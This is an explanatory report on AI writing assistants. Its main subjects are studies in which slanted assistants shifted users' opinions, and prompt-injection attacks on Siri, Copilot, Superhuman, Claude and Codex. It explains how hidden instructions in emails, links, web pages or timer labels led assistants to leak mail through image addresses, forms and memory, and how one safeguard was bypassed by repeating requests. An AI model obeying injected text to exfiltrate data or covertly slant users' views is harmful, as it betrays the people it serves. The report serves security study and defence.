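Experience with AI may not make people more careful. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers edited scientific abstracts. Those who did not know whether a person or an AI had written an abstract thought the AI abstracts were closer to ready and intended to change them less. Frequent AI users edited AI text no differently from people with less experience.

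### Writing assistants that shift opinions

A writing assistant can also influence what its user thinks. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in the posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the participants' own opinions in a survey afterwards.

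*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in March 2026, reports two further experiments with 2,582 people. As participants wrote, an AI assistant suggested continuations that favoured one side of an issue. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people with felony convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, even when people did not accept the suggested text. If so, people may be influenced by a suggestion even if they keep it out of their document. Most participants did not notice the bias, and warnings made little difference.

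The researchers slanted these assistants themselves, without prompt injection, so the experiments mainly show what an assistant's maker, or anyone else who controls its system prompt, could do. An injected instruction in one email would normally affect one summary or reply, whereas these assistants kept making suggestions while the participant wrote. An injection that stayed in an assistant's memory, as the companies behind some "Summarize with AI" buttons intended, would more closely match the experiments.

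An assistant can have some effect even without a deliberate slant. *Reactive Writers* (2026) points out that even models that seem neutral have political and moral biases, and that any assistant has to choose which arguments and examples to suggest. Röttger and colleagues, who used ordinary commercial models, showed paragraphs from their main study to 7,996 new readers. The AI versions moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than the writers' own paragraphs. The difference was 2.9 points for the AI paragraphs that had most changed how the writer came across, and was not significant for those that had changed it least.

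Whether AI makes writing more or less opinionated may depend on how people use it. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a model as they liked. Extensive use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side, whereas the AI paragraphs in Röttger's study sounded more opinionated. Röttger's models always received the writer's opinion first, while some of Abdulhai's participants had the model write most of the essay. Abdulhai's participants also chose how much to use the model, so those without a strong opinion may have relied on it more.

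## When a writing tool can also read private data and take actions

When a manipulated writing tool can only return text, a person has to act on that text before it does harm, for example by calling a scammer's number or sending a reply that accepts the wrong price. An assistant that can search the user's mail and send messages may cause harm without anyone acting on its output. Anyone who gets an instruction into its prompt might be able to obtain the user's private data (*exfiltration*) or make the assistant change something on the device.

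In September 2026, Apple's writing features became part of Siri, which can also read private data and take actions. The added risk depends on how much of Siri's access is available to a text-editing request, which Apple has only partly documented.

### What a writing request can reach on Apple devices

With Writing Tools, the model receives the selected text and returns text. Apple does not describe any way for the model to search the user's mail or use another app.

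Siri AI has far more access. According to Apple (2026), it can search personal messages and files, read the screen, get current information from the web, and take actions in apps. MacTech (2026), relaying Apple's explanation, reports that a system orchestrator connects Siri to the Spotlight index (the device's search catalogue) and to a set of app actions called the App Toolbox. Both work entirely on the device. This limits who else can see the data, but it doesn't stop an injected instruction from misusing Siri's legitimate access.

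Write with Siri falls somewhere between the two. To imitate how the user writes to each contact, it must use information from outside the document, but Apple doesn't say whether the model reads old messages or only a stored description of the user's style.

It is also unclear whether an ordinary edit, such as making one paragraph friendlier, can trigger a search of the user's mail. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* covers Siri's access to personal information and its writing help in separate paragraphs and doesn't connect them. Apple's privacy page of September 14, 2026 says that Apple Intelligence uses information from across the user's apps and identifies the data a model needs for the task, but the page sets no separate limit for writing requests.

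If Apple confines an edit to the text being edited, a hidden instruction in that text can do no more than it could in Writing Tools. If Siri can use all its tools during an edit, the same instruction could start a search or an action. Intriago describes how a user can edit an email with Siri and then ask Siri to send it in the same conversation. If the original text is still in the model's prompt when the user asks, an instruction that had no effect on the edit might still affect how Siri sends the email.

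### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, describes what he calls the "lethal trifecta", three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an assistant:

- The assistant has access to private data.
- It reads untrusted content, meaning text that an attacker could have written.
- It has a way to send data out.

The untrusted content supplies the attacker's instruction, and the way out delivers the private data to the attacker. If any of the three is missing, the theft fails. Willison argues that removing one of them is the only reliable protection. He considers a defence that catches 99% of attacks inadequate, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. He thinks the way out is usually the easiest to remove, since strangers' text can reach an assistant by many routes.

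The table applies the conditions to several kinds of writing help.

| Tool | Private data | Untrusted content | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rewrite | Only what the selection contains | Only if someone else wrote part of the selection | None in the tool, though the user may send the result |
| Summary of one email | That email | Yes | Only if the summary can load images or include links |
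| Summary of recent mail | Every email it covers | Yes, if any of them came from a stranger | Only if the summary can load images or include links |
| Assistant that searches mail and drafts replies | Potentially the whole mailbox | Yes, including the email it is answering | The reply itself, and any other action it can take |

A plain rewrite rarely meets all three conditions. Someone might paste a stranger's paragraph into a confidential report and rewrite the whole thing, but the result would normally go back into the same document. Even a tool that can send data out can be fairly safe if it reads little. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, by the security company PromptArmor, reports that Grammarly's document editor could leak data through images. PromptArmor considered the risk low because the AI seemed to read only the open document and the user's requests, so private data and hostile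 text would seldom be in the prompt together.

When a tool summarizes a single email from an attacker, there is little to steal because the attacker wrote it, unless it's part of a long thread that includes other people's replies. Summarizing all the morning's mail is much riskier because it puts the attacker's message in the same prompt as messages from the user's bank or doctor.

An assistant that drafts replies can leak data without any image or link. Suppose a stranger writes to ask for a meeting and hides an instruction in the message to list the user's other appointments that week. The assistant looks them up and includes them in a polite reply, which the user skims and sends. Only the user's review could have stopped the leak, and Röttger and colleagues found such review to be a weak safeguard.

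Willison applied this reasoning to Siri in March 2025, when Apple postponed its "more personalized" version. He guessed that security was the reason, although Apple had said only that the work was taking longer than expected. In *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features*, he called access to apps plus the power to act "the worst possible combination for prompt injection attacks". After Apple announced Siri AI in June 2026, Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* pointed out that Siri AI meets all three conditions. No independent researchers had tested it at that time.

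### Altered details and altered actions

Apple uses Willison's conditions to advise app developers in its talk *Secure your app* (2026). It widens the third condition from sending data out to any action with a side effect, because an attacker may want to spend the user's money or delete files instead of stealing information.

Developers specify what Siri can do in their apps through *App Intents*, which describe individual actions such as deleting a photo or setting a timer. The model uses these descriptions to select an action and fill in the details. NowSecure (2026), which tests mobile app security, points out that an app still controls which actions it offers but no longer controls when Siri selects them. Siri can also run several actions in a row, in different apps, to complete one request.

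An injected instruction can change the details of an action or which action the model takes. Apple calls changing the details *data poisoning*. In its example, the user asks to send a message to their mother, and the injected text makes the message go to the attacker. Apple calls changing the action itself *action poisoning*. In its example, the user makes a typical writing-tool request, to summarize an email, but the model opens a malicious web page and attaches the email's text to the page's address.

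Data poisoning may be harder for a user to catch than an unexpected web page or deleted photo, provided that Siri shows those actions at all. Someone who has asked Siri to send a message expects it to send one, and will discover the problem only by checking the recipient.

#### The timer label

The talk's example is an invented app for tea drinkers that can organise a party. The app's model reads the user's calendar and a feed of friends' posts. Apple treats both as untrusted because anyone can send a calendar invitation and friends can post anything. The model's possible actions include ordering tea, which costs money, and posting publicly, which could reveal private information.

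Even setting a timer to brew the tea can be risky, because the model writes the timer's optional text label. An injected instruction could make the model store another instruction in that label. When the user later asks Siri to list the timers, the label becomes part of the new prompt, and the stored instruction can take effect. By then, the user may have deleted the invitation that started the attack, and a request to list one's own timers doesn't appear to involve a stranger's text. Apple concludes that it would be unsafe to let Siri set every timer without asking for confirmation.

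*CoSnitch* (2026), by the security company Varonis, describes a similar attack on Microsoft Copilot that used a web page with an instruction hidden in its text. When a user asked Copilot to summarise the page, Copilot saved the instruction to its permanent memory and returned a normal-looking summary. The instruction could influence every later conversation until the user found and deleted it, and changing the account password did not remove it. Unlike the "Summarize with AI" buttons, which carried their instruction in a link, this attack needed only an ordinary request for a summary.

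Another Microsoft product, Copilot Cowork, could send email to the user's own inbox without approval, which seemed as safe as setting a timer. Willison explained in May 2026 that these emails could contain images from outside servers, so opening one could leak data to an attacker.

### How data leaves through an image address

A web address can carry data as well as identify a page or picture. The part after the server's name can contain almost any text, and the server can record it in a log. If an app requests a picture from an attacker's server using an address that ends in the user's hotel booking number, the attacker can read the number in the log, even if the picture doesn't exist.

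A typical theft has four steps:

1. The attacker sends an email that contains an instruction, which may be hidden. The user does not have to open it.
2. The user asks the assistant to summarise recent mail. The assistant gathers the latest emails, including the attacker's, and puts them into the prompt.
3. The model writes the summary and, following the instruction, adds an image. It copies text from the other emails into the image's address.
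4. The app displays the answer. To show the image, it sends a request to the address, and the copied text reaches the attacker.

At step 3, the model's output is still only text. It turns into a request because many assistants let the model format its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images, and the app automatically loads any image the notation describes. The image can be a single pixel, too small to notice. A link would also work, but only if the user clicked it. If the assistant can open web pages, the attacker doesn't need an image, because the model can request the address directly.

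Some services use a list called a *content security policy* to restrict which servers the browser may load images from. Attackers then look for an approved server that they control or that will pass the data on to them. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, had approved a domain whose registration later expired. According to Willison, researchers registered the domain and received customer data from Salesforce's AI agent.

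An attacker can also extract data when the model isn't allowed to compose an address. Anthropic's Claude could open only addresses typed by the user, returned by a web search or found on a page it had already opened. A researcher, Ayush Paul, built a site with a separate link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to find the user's profile by following the links one letter at a time. The sequence of links spelled out the user's name, and Paul obtained the user's home city and employer the same way. By the time Willison wrote about it in July 2026, Anthropic had stopped Claude from following links on the pages it opened.

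### Cases in mail and chat assistants

The attack on Superhuman, an email program that Grammarly had acquired, followed the four steps closely. PromptArmor wrote in its injected email that the user must be able to give feedback on the search results, and gave a form's address. Superhuman blocked images from unknown servers but allowed them from Google Docs, which shares its web domain with Google Forms. A Google Form can accept an answer included in its address, so when the browser tried to load that address as an image, it submitted the user's emails to the attacker's form.

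PromptArmor obtained the full text of several sensitive emails in one answer and parts of more than 40 in another. The company hid its instruction in white text but says this wasn't necessary, because the user never had to open the email.

A related product, Superhuman Go, could read web pages and connect to the user's other accounts. PromptArmor asked it about a page of customer reviews and whether anything in the user's mail would help answer the reviews. The page contained an injection, and the reply included a one-pixel image that sent out financial figures from an email. PromptArmor later found that OpenAI's Codex could leak mail through a Google Form when a user asked it to sort their inbox. PromptArmor reported the problem in April 2026 and says OpenAI has fixed it.

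An earlier case, EchoLeak, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. The security company Aim Security planted instructions in a single email, and Copilot followed them when the recipient asked about something unrelated. The instructions made Copilot leak private data through an image that loaded automatically. Scientific American reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw before any attacker was known to have used it.

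#### The Varonis attacks on Copilot

Varonis found three data-theft attacks on Copilot that begin with a link instead of an email's text. The link leads to a genuine Microsoft page and contains a prompt. When the victim clicks it, Copilot runs the prompt as though the victim had typed it.

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version. Copilot had a safeguard that removed private information from the web addresses it opened, but only on the first request, so Varonis told Copilot to do everything twice. The attacker's server could then reply with new instructions to send more information, such as the user's location or a summary of the last conversation. The attack continued even if the victim closed the tab.

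Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a flaw in the business version's search feature, listed as CVE-2026-42824 in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws. The prompt told Copilot to find an email and put its subject line, which can include a login code, into an image address. Microsoft's software turned images into harmless text only after the answer was complete, but the browser displayed the answer as the model wrote it, so the image request had already been sent. The content security policy allowed images from Microsoft's Bing search engine, whose image search passed the request on to the attacker's server. The Next Web reports that Microsoft assigned the CVE number on June 4, 2026 and rated the flaw critical.

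Besides the memory attack, the CoSnitch report describes the theft of data from Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar accounts that the user had connected to Copilot. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password.

| Case | How the instruction got in | How the data got out | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An email | An image that loaded automatically | Microsoft fixed it before any known use |
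| Superhuman | An email | An image address that submitted a form | Superhuman disabled the features on December 8, 2025, three days after the report, and released fixes until January 11, 2026 |
| Reprompt | A link to Copilot | Web addresses that Copilot opened | Microsoft had fixed it by late January 2026 |
| SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) | A link to Copilot | An image request that Bing passed on | Microsoft had fixed it by June 15, 2026 |
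| CoSnitch | A link to Copilot | A web address that Copilot opened | Microsoft fixed it on August 18, 2026, about eight months after the report |

Security researchers carried out all of these attacks as demonstrations. Varonis has seen no evidence that criminals used CoSnitch. Neither Varonis nor PromptArmor gives a success rate, so their reports show that the thefts were possible but not how reliably the attacks worked.

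### What carries over to built-in writing tools

These products are all chat or mail assistants. Nobody appears to have published a report of a comparable theft through Apple's Writing Tools, Write with Siri, Notepad or Click to Do. The individual mistakes, such as approving a server that hosts forms, are also specific to the products where they were found. The link attacks apply least to writing tools, because they depend on a web address that opens the assistant with a prompt already filled in.

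EchoLeak and the Superhuman attack are more relevant to Siri AI. In both, the user asked an ordinary question, and the assistant put private mail and a stranger's instruction into one prompt. Siri AI can combine the two in the same way when a user asks it to answer an email with details from other messages. RSAC's attack on Apple's earlier on-device model makes it plausible that a Siri model could follow injected text, but that test did not involve searching mail or sending it anywhere.

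The routes by which Siri could leak private data are less clear. Siri can send messages and use other apps, and Apple says it can search the web. Apple does not say whether Siri's answers can load images from outside servers or whether the model can choose which web addresses to open. If neither is possible, an attacker would have to use a message or an app action, and Apple can make Siri ask the user before either one. Apple engineers said in the *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026) that they restrict what the model may do and treat untrusted content as data, not instructions.

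Two people with the same iPhone and version of iOS may still face different risks, because each app they install can add actions to Siri. NowSecure warns that a developer's configuration mistake could expose sensitive functions or information.

On Windows, Notepad's commands and Click to Do's rewrites only return text, so a hidden instruction can alter the result but cannot search the user's mail. A hidden instruction could do more if the user chooses the Click to Do option that sends the selected text to Copilot, which has a memory and may have access to connected accounts. The user probably sees this option as one more choice in the same menu.

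SearchLeak is also a warning for any tool that streams its output, as Notepad does. Streaming alone does not leak anything, but a program that also loads images or opens addresses in the model's output may do so before the finished text is checked.

### The Notepad flaw that did not involve AI

A different Notepad flaw, CVE-2026-20841, let an attacker run commands on a victim's computer. The flaw was in how Notepad handled links in Markdown files. It is easy to mistake for a failure of the AI writing tools because Microsoft had recently added both those tools and Markdown support to what used to be a very basic program.

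Skliarenko and Wang (2026) explain in *CVE-2026-20841* that Notepad displays files ending in ".md" as formatted Markdown. When the user clicked a link in such a file, Notepad checked the address and passed it to Windows, which opened it with whatever program handles that type of address. The check let through addresses that could run a file or start the Windows app installer, so a click could launch an attacker's program with the user's permissions.

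The victim had to download the file, open it in Notepad and click the link. Windows doesn't open ".md" files in Notepad by default, so the victim had to choose it. No language model read the file, so this wasn't prompt injection, and turning off Notepad's writing tools would have made no difference. Microsoft fixed the flaw in February 2026 by limiting these links to local files and ordinary web addresses.

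## Where the text is processed and who can see it

Pressing Rewrite may send the text to a server, so a user can disclose private text without any attack. The model may run on the user's device, on the tool maker's ordinary servers, on servers designed so that even their operator can't read requests, or at an outside company that the user or an app developer has chosen.

| Route | What leaves the device | What the provider keeps | Who could read the text | How an outsider could check |
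|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the device (Phi Silica, Apple's on-device model) | No source text | No source text | Anyone with access to the device | Watch the device's network traffic |
| Ordinary cloud (Notepad's subscription features) | The selected text | Microsoft says it keeps neither the text nor the result | Microsoft, during processing | No direct way |
| Private Cloud Compute (larger Apple Intelligence requests) | The data the request needs | Apple says no content, only details such as the request's size | Only the user, if the design works as Apple describes | Inspect the server software that Apple publishes |
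| Outside provider (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini) | The request and any text sent with it | Depends on the provider's terms | The provider | No direct way |

### On the device

Phi Silica, the model behind Click to Do's rewrites and summaries, runs on the Copilot+ PC. Microsoft says the PC also analyses the screenshot locally, starting only when the user opens Click to Do, and keeps no screen content after completing the request. If the user sends something to another app, Click to Do saves a temporary file on the PC to transfer it. Apple also runs many features locally, including an on-device model that identifies priority notifications.

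Processing text on the device keeps it from the provider but does not protect against instructions hidden in the text. Such instructions can reach Phi Silica just as they would reach a cloud model, and RSAC's attack was on a model that runs on the device. If someone summarises a stranger's contract with a local model, Microsoft does not receive the contract, but the stranger may still be able to influence the summary. If someone sends their own diary entry to a cloud model, the provider receives the entry, though it contains no stranger's instructions.

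Local processing also doesn't guarantee that the text stays on the device afterwards, since an injected instruction may make an assistant send it out.

### Ordinary servers

Notepad's subscription features send the selected text to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which returns the result. The user has to sign in with a Microsoft account, so Microsoft can link a request to a person. Microsoft says it does not store the text or the result after processing. Notepad can also use a local model, which keeps the text on the PC.

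Users have to trust Microsoft to keep this promise. Encryption protects the text on its way to Azure, but the service has to decrypt it before the model can process it. An outsider can see that Notepad has contacted the server, but not whether the server deleted the text.

Apple processes some Siri requests on ordinary servers. According to Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, Siri may send Apple the user's audio, contacts and location to process a request, without linking them to the user's Apple Account. Apple stores the audio only if the user has opted in to a programme for improving Siri.

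In *AppleStorm*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Magid (2025) examined the data Apple devices send. Apple makes this difficult with certificate pinning, which causes an app to reject the substitute certificates researchers use to read encrypted traffic. Magid found that Siri sent message data and a list of active apps to an Apple server even for tasks Magid classed as on-device, such as sending a message. Siri still worked when that server was blocked. Writing Tools, by contrast, connected to Private Cloud Compute.

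These tests predate Siri AI, so they don't show what it sends. Magid also pointed out that Siri and Apple Intelligence had separate privacy policies, although users could hardly tell which they were using. That matters more now that Siri also handles writing.

### Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is Apple's system for running models that are too large for a phone or computer. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 post that introduced it, sets five requirements:

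- *Stateless computation.* The server may use personal data only to fulfil the request. Nobody except the user may see the data, including Apple's staff, and the server must not keep any of it afterwards, even in a log.
- *Enforceable guarantees.* The design has to make forbidden behaviour technically impossible. AI Engineer, a conference organiser, summarises this as removing prohibited capabilities "rather than merely forbid their use".
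- *No privileged runtime access.* Administrators must have no special way in, even to fix a fault. Apple therefore left out remote shells, which let an administrator type commands into a distant computer, and interactive debugging, according to a passage quoted by Gruber (2024).
- *Non-targetability.* An attacker should not be able to single out one person's requests. Requests pass through relays run by other companies, which hide the user's internet address from Apple. Magid saw Writing Tools use relays at Cloudflare and Fastly.
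- *Verifiable transparency.* Researchers must be able to confirm that the servers run the software Apple has published.

The last requirement depends on *attestation*, a signed statement from the server's hardware that identifies the software the server is running. The user's device checks this statement against a public log and encrypts the request so that only servers running listed software can read it. If Apple installed software that saved requests, devices should refuse to use those servers unless the software was listed in the log, where researchers could find it.

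Most users can't check this themselves, so they depend on researchers who can. Apple has published tools for these researchers and offered up to $1 million for the most serious flaws, as AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* (2024) reported. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) called the design far better than many others, but noted that the promise to retain nothing can hold only if Apple uses PCC to run models, not to train them; Apple's post mentioned only running them.

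Attestation identifies the software a server is running, but it can't show that a model will ignore an instruction hidden in the text. PCC could process an email containing such an instruction exactly as promised and still return a false summary.

#### Which writing requests go there

In a December 2025 version of its privacy page, Apple said the device might send an email to Private Cloud Compute when the user proofread or edited it with Writing Tools. A model on the device determined whether the task needed a server. The version dated September 14, 2026 uses image generation as its example instead, so it no longer shows which writing requests might leave the device.

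If users turn on the Apple Intelligence Report under Privacy & Security in Settings, the device logs the requests it sends to Private Cloud Compute and to outside providers, and users can export the log as a file. Apple may collect the approximate size of a request and its response, the features used and the time taken. Apple says these details do not identify the user.

Apple's promise that PCC keeps nothing does not cover copies stored elsewhere. The new Siri app syncs past conversations between a user's devices through iCloud, according to Apple's announcement, quoted in 9to5Mac's *iOS 27 adds three new iPhone features I've been really loving*. A draft edited in that app could therefore remain in the user's history after PCC deletes it.

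### The extension to Google's data centres

Until 2026, PCC ran only on Apple's own chips in its own data centres. On June 8, 2026, Apple announced that PCC would also run on Google Cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the Google servers are for the most demanding tasks, including complex reasoning and the work of agents. A request that makes Siri search the user's mail before drafting a reply might need them, though a simple change of tone probably doesn't.

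The five requirements stay the same, but the new servers use NVIDIA graphics processors, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. They rely partly on *confidential computing*, in which the hardware encrypts a program's memory so that the owner of the machine can't read it. Apple does not consider this sufficient, because someone who controls the rest of the machine might still learn secrets indirectly, for instance from how long an operation takes. Apple therefore applies its rules on transparency and administrator access to all the software on the server, not only to the encrypted part.

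Apple also keeps a permanent record of every Google Cloud machine in the system, to make it harder to add a tampered one undetected. For parts that could leak user data if compromised, attestation relies on security hardware from at least two independent vendors, so defeating one vendor's hardware is not enough. The encryption keys sit in a separate protected environment that receives no outside input.

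Apple devices accept only server software that Apple has approved. If the design works, Google can't read the requests, even though it owns the building and the machines. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) say in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that the platform meets Apple's requirements, but they work for Google, which helped build it.

In its June announcement, Apple said the Google servers would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during the summer preview. It is unclear whether all the protections were in place when Apple released iOS 27 in September. Apple also promised to publish the software, give researchers access to live servers and update its security guide later in the year.

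### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

Before iOS 27, Apple Intelligence tried to process requests on the device first, then on Apple's servers, and asked the user's permission before using ChatGPT, according to 9to5Mac. Magid found that requests to ChatGPT went to OpenAI through Apple's servers, and that Apple's Siri search service also received copies of some of them.

One request can therefore leave records at both OpenAI and Apple. OpenAI handles its copy under its own terms. Apple may store all of the user's requests, including audio and transcripts, if the user has enabled the ChatGPT extension and opted in to help improve Siri, according to Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*.

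An app can also use an outside provider. In *What's new in the Foundation Models framework*, Hornberger and Li (2026) told developers that their apps could now use Apple's on-device model, PCC, or models from Anthropic and Google. Developers can switch between them with little work, so two apps with identical Rewrite buttons may send text to different companies.

An app can change models partway through a task. In the Apple engineers' demonstration, a crafts app analysed photos on the device and then switched to PCC for project ideas, transferring the whole conversation. If an app switched to an outside provider's model in the same way, the provider could receive text the user had entered while the app was still using the local model. Hornberger and Li advised developers to consider "privacy boundaries" when they use this feature.

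Google now has three roles on Apple devices. Apple used the technology behind Gemini to build its own models, but this does not send users' text to Google. Google also houses some Private Cloud Compute servers, but it should not be able to read the text they process. Google receives text as the provider only when an app sends a request to Gemini itself.

Microsoft says that when Click to Do on Windows sends a selection to Bing or Copilot, the provider the user chose is responsible for the results.

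### What users can turn off

*Siri Classic brings old things back to life* (Fleishman, 2026) reports that Apple removed the single switch for Apple Intelligence in iOS 27, iPadOS 27 and macOS 27. Users now have to turn features off one by one, and the setting for Siri's writing help is in Screen Time, which Apple designed largely for parental controls.

In *Get rid of Siri AI's aggressive writing controls in Mail*, Moren (2026) describes turning off Writing Assistance after an offer of writing help appeared in an email draft. Moren had to turn on Content & Privacy in Screen Time first, then close and reopen the draft after turning off Writing Assistance.

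| What to turn off | Where |
|---|---|
| Siri's writing assistance | Screen Time > Content & Privacy Restrictions (Content & Privacy on a Mac) > Siri > Writing Assistance |
| ChatGPT through Apple's extension | The same Siri menu > Extensions |
| Siri AI as a whole | The same Siri menu > Siri Classic |
| Apple Intelligence's use of information from a particular app | Settings > Siri > Excluded Apps |
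| Apple's message summaries | Settings > Apps > Messages (iPhone), or Messages > Settings > General (Mac) |
| Apple's email summaries | Settings > Apps > Mail (iPhone), or Mail > Settings > Viewing (Mac) |
| Apple's notification summaries | Settings > Notifications > Summarize Notifications |
| Click to Do | Settings > Privacy & security > Click to Do |
| Notepad's AI features | Notepad's own settings |

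Some users will see different names. Apple's *Change Intelligence & Siri settings in Screen Time on Mac* calls the menu "Intelligence & Siri" and the feature "Writing Tools". It says the options depend on the version of Siri and the region. Switching to Siri Classic probably brings back the older Writing Tools panel.

These settings reduce different risks. Turning off Extensions keeps text from ChatGPT, but Apple's own models can still follow an injected instruction. Turning off message summaries stops the phone from automatically giving strangers' messages to a model, though those messages may never have been at risk of disclosure to a provider. Click to Do is on by default, and users can disable it but not remove it.

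### What developers and administrators can turn off

Apple gives each standard text field a `writingToolsBehavior` property, which developers can use to restrict Writing Tools on text such as a medical note or a legal quotation. With the "none" setting, the field does not offer Writing Tools. The "limited" setting allows the panel but not edits made directly in the text. Developers can also mark passages within a field, such as quotations or blocks of code, that Writing Tools should leave unchanged. This protects their wording, but the passages may still be sent to the model.

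A user can still copy text from an excluded field into Notes and rewrite it there. It is also unclear whether the property hides the text from Siri AI, which can read what is on the screen.

Organisations can restrict these features on all the devices they manage. Apple's management settings have let them block Writing Tools and outside providers such as ChatGPT since the iOS 18 generation. Windows has policies for turning off Click to Do and Notepad's AI features. On a work or school PC, Click to Do replaces Ask Copilot with Ask Microsoft 365 Copilot, which follows the organisation's privacy policies.

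### Rewriting to hide the writer's emotions

A writing tool may also protect privacy by removing information from text before other people see it. *Evaluating Apple Intelligence's Writing Tools for Privacy* (Soumik, Hasan and Shahid, 2025) tests whether Apple's rewrites hide a writer's emotions from emotion-detection software. A scammer, for example, might use such software to choose when to approach someone.

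The researchers used two public collections of short texts that people had labelled by emotion, one of Twitter messages and one of everyday conversations. They picked 40 texts for each emotion and ran each through Rewrite, Professional, Friendly and Concise by hand on a MacBook, because Apple offered no way to automate this. They then used seven models to identify the emotion. They had trained five of them on the original collections and only prompted the other two, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

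The table shows how often the five trained models named the right emotion in the Twitter messages, on average.

| Emotion | Original | Rewrite | Professional | Friendly | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 97% | 68% | 41% | 45% | 87% |
| Sadness | 99% | 73% | 50% | 54% | 78% |
| Love | 98% | 51% | 39% | 36% | 67% |
| Joy | 94% | 79% | 79% | 74% | 82% |
| Fear | 98% | 81% | 56% | 52% | 85% |
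| Surprise | 100% | 54% | 26% | 37% | 56% |

The Professional and Friendly settings hid the most emotion, while Concise usually left the emotional words in place. The best setting also depended on the emotion. In the conversations, Friendly cut detection of disgust from 79% to 16%, but Professional cut it only to 68%. For happiness, Professional cut detection from 88% to 47%, while Friendly made almost no difference, presumably because friendly text sounds happy.

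The results for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 are harder to trust. GPT-4o scored exactly 13.5% on angry Twitter messages after each of the four commands, although the commands produced quite different texts. With 40 texts, 13.5% would also mean that it got 5.4 of them right.

The study also doesn't show how well the method would work against an attacker who expected it. The trained models had learned from unedited text, but an attacker could train a model on Apple's rewrites instead. All the texts were short, and the researchers did not compare Apple's tool with other rewriting software.

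The protection applies only after the rewrite, when the text reaches a recipient or a social network, because the model doing the rewriting still receives the original. Soumik and colleagues treated Writing Tools as fully on-device, but Apple said at the end of 2025 that the feature might send an email to Private Cloud Compute (PCC).

Hiding an emotion can also change the message. Friendly turned "I feel mad that you grabbed the toy" into "I was really looking forward to playing with that toy", which leaves out both the anger and the accusation. In another case, the writer said only that they had not felt humiliated, but Friendly added that they had felt embarrassed.

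## Which defences work and how far

Some defences against prompt injection are *deterministic controls*, which are rules that ordinary software enforces regardless of the model's output. For example, a rewriting tool with no access to email can't send any. Others are *probabilistic controls*, which make a model less likely to obey injected text, or more likely to notice it, but can't guarantee either.

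Apple's June 2026 advice to app developers is to start with deterministic controls, because their guarantees are easier to audit, and then add probabilistic ones. Microsoft also prefers deterministic controls in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (July 2025), but says they are not always possible. For instance, nobody yet has a deterministic way to detect an injection.

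### Why fixed tests mislead

Developers often test a defence on a fixed set of known attacks and can adjust it until those attacks fail. A real attacker can then change the attack until it works, so an *adaptive* test lets the attacker revise each failed attempt with the defence in place.

Even an attacker who learns nothing from failure benefits from repetition. If a defence lets through 1% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

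1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The attacker can then send the successful text to many people.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The researchers' programs proposed attacks, scored the results and used the best attacks to write the next batch. More than 500 people also took part in an attack competition. Against most of the defences, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. On a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

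*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in one of Google's own models. The table gives attack success rates from both studies.

| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting (marking the untrusted text) | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeating the user's request after the text) | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
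| Meta SecAlign (a model trained to resist injection) | 2% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 (also trained to resist injection) | 18% | Up to 94.6% |

The two Gemini figures come from different sets of tasks, so the gap between them is approximate. All these tests targeted agents that call tools, and the attackers could see the result of each attempt. Someone who emails an injection to a stranger doesn't see the resulting summary, but can practise on a device with the same writing tool.

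### Cleaning characters and markers

The first defence is to clean the text before the tokenizer processes it. Ordinary software deletes or escapes strings that spell special tokens and removes characters that have no visible shape. This takes little computing, and the removed characters can't affect the model. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in systems built on language models, also recommends comparing the raw text with the cleaned version and logging what the software removed. A writing tool could use this comparison to warn the user, since ordinary correspondence doesn't need hundreds of invisible characters.

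Cleaning works only if the rule covers the characters an attacker uses. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026) describes a cleaner that removes everything Unicode classes as a format control. That class includes the tag characters, the zero-width characters that Graves tested and the right-to-left override that RSAC used. It does not include variation selectors, which can hide text inside an emoji, because Unicode classes them as marks.

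Such a broad rule also damages legitimate text. Format controls join several emoji into a single family emoji and keep certain letters apart in Persian spelling. The flags of England, Scotland and Wales are emoji made with tag characters. In Arabic and Hebrew, direction controls can keep an English name or a phone number in the right place.

Narrower rules would avoid most of this damage. Software could keep a joiner between two emoji and allow tags only in a recognised flag. It could leave direction controls in place but have filters check the text in both the order displayed and the order stored. The filter could then have read RSAC's backwards words. These rules take more work to write and test than one that deletes a whole class of characters.

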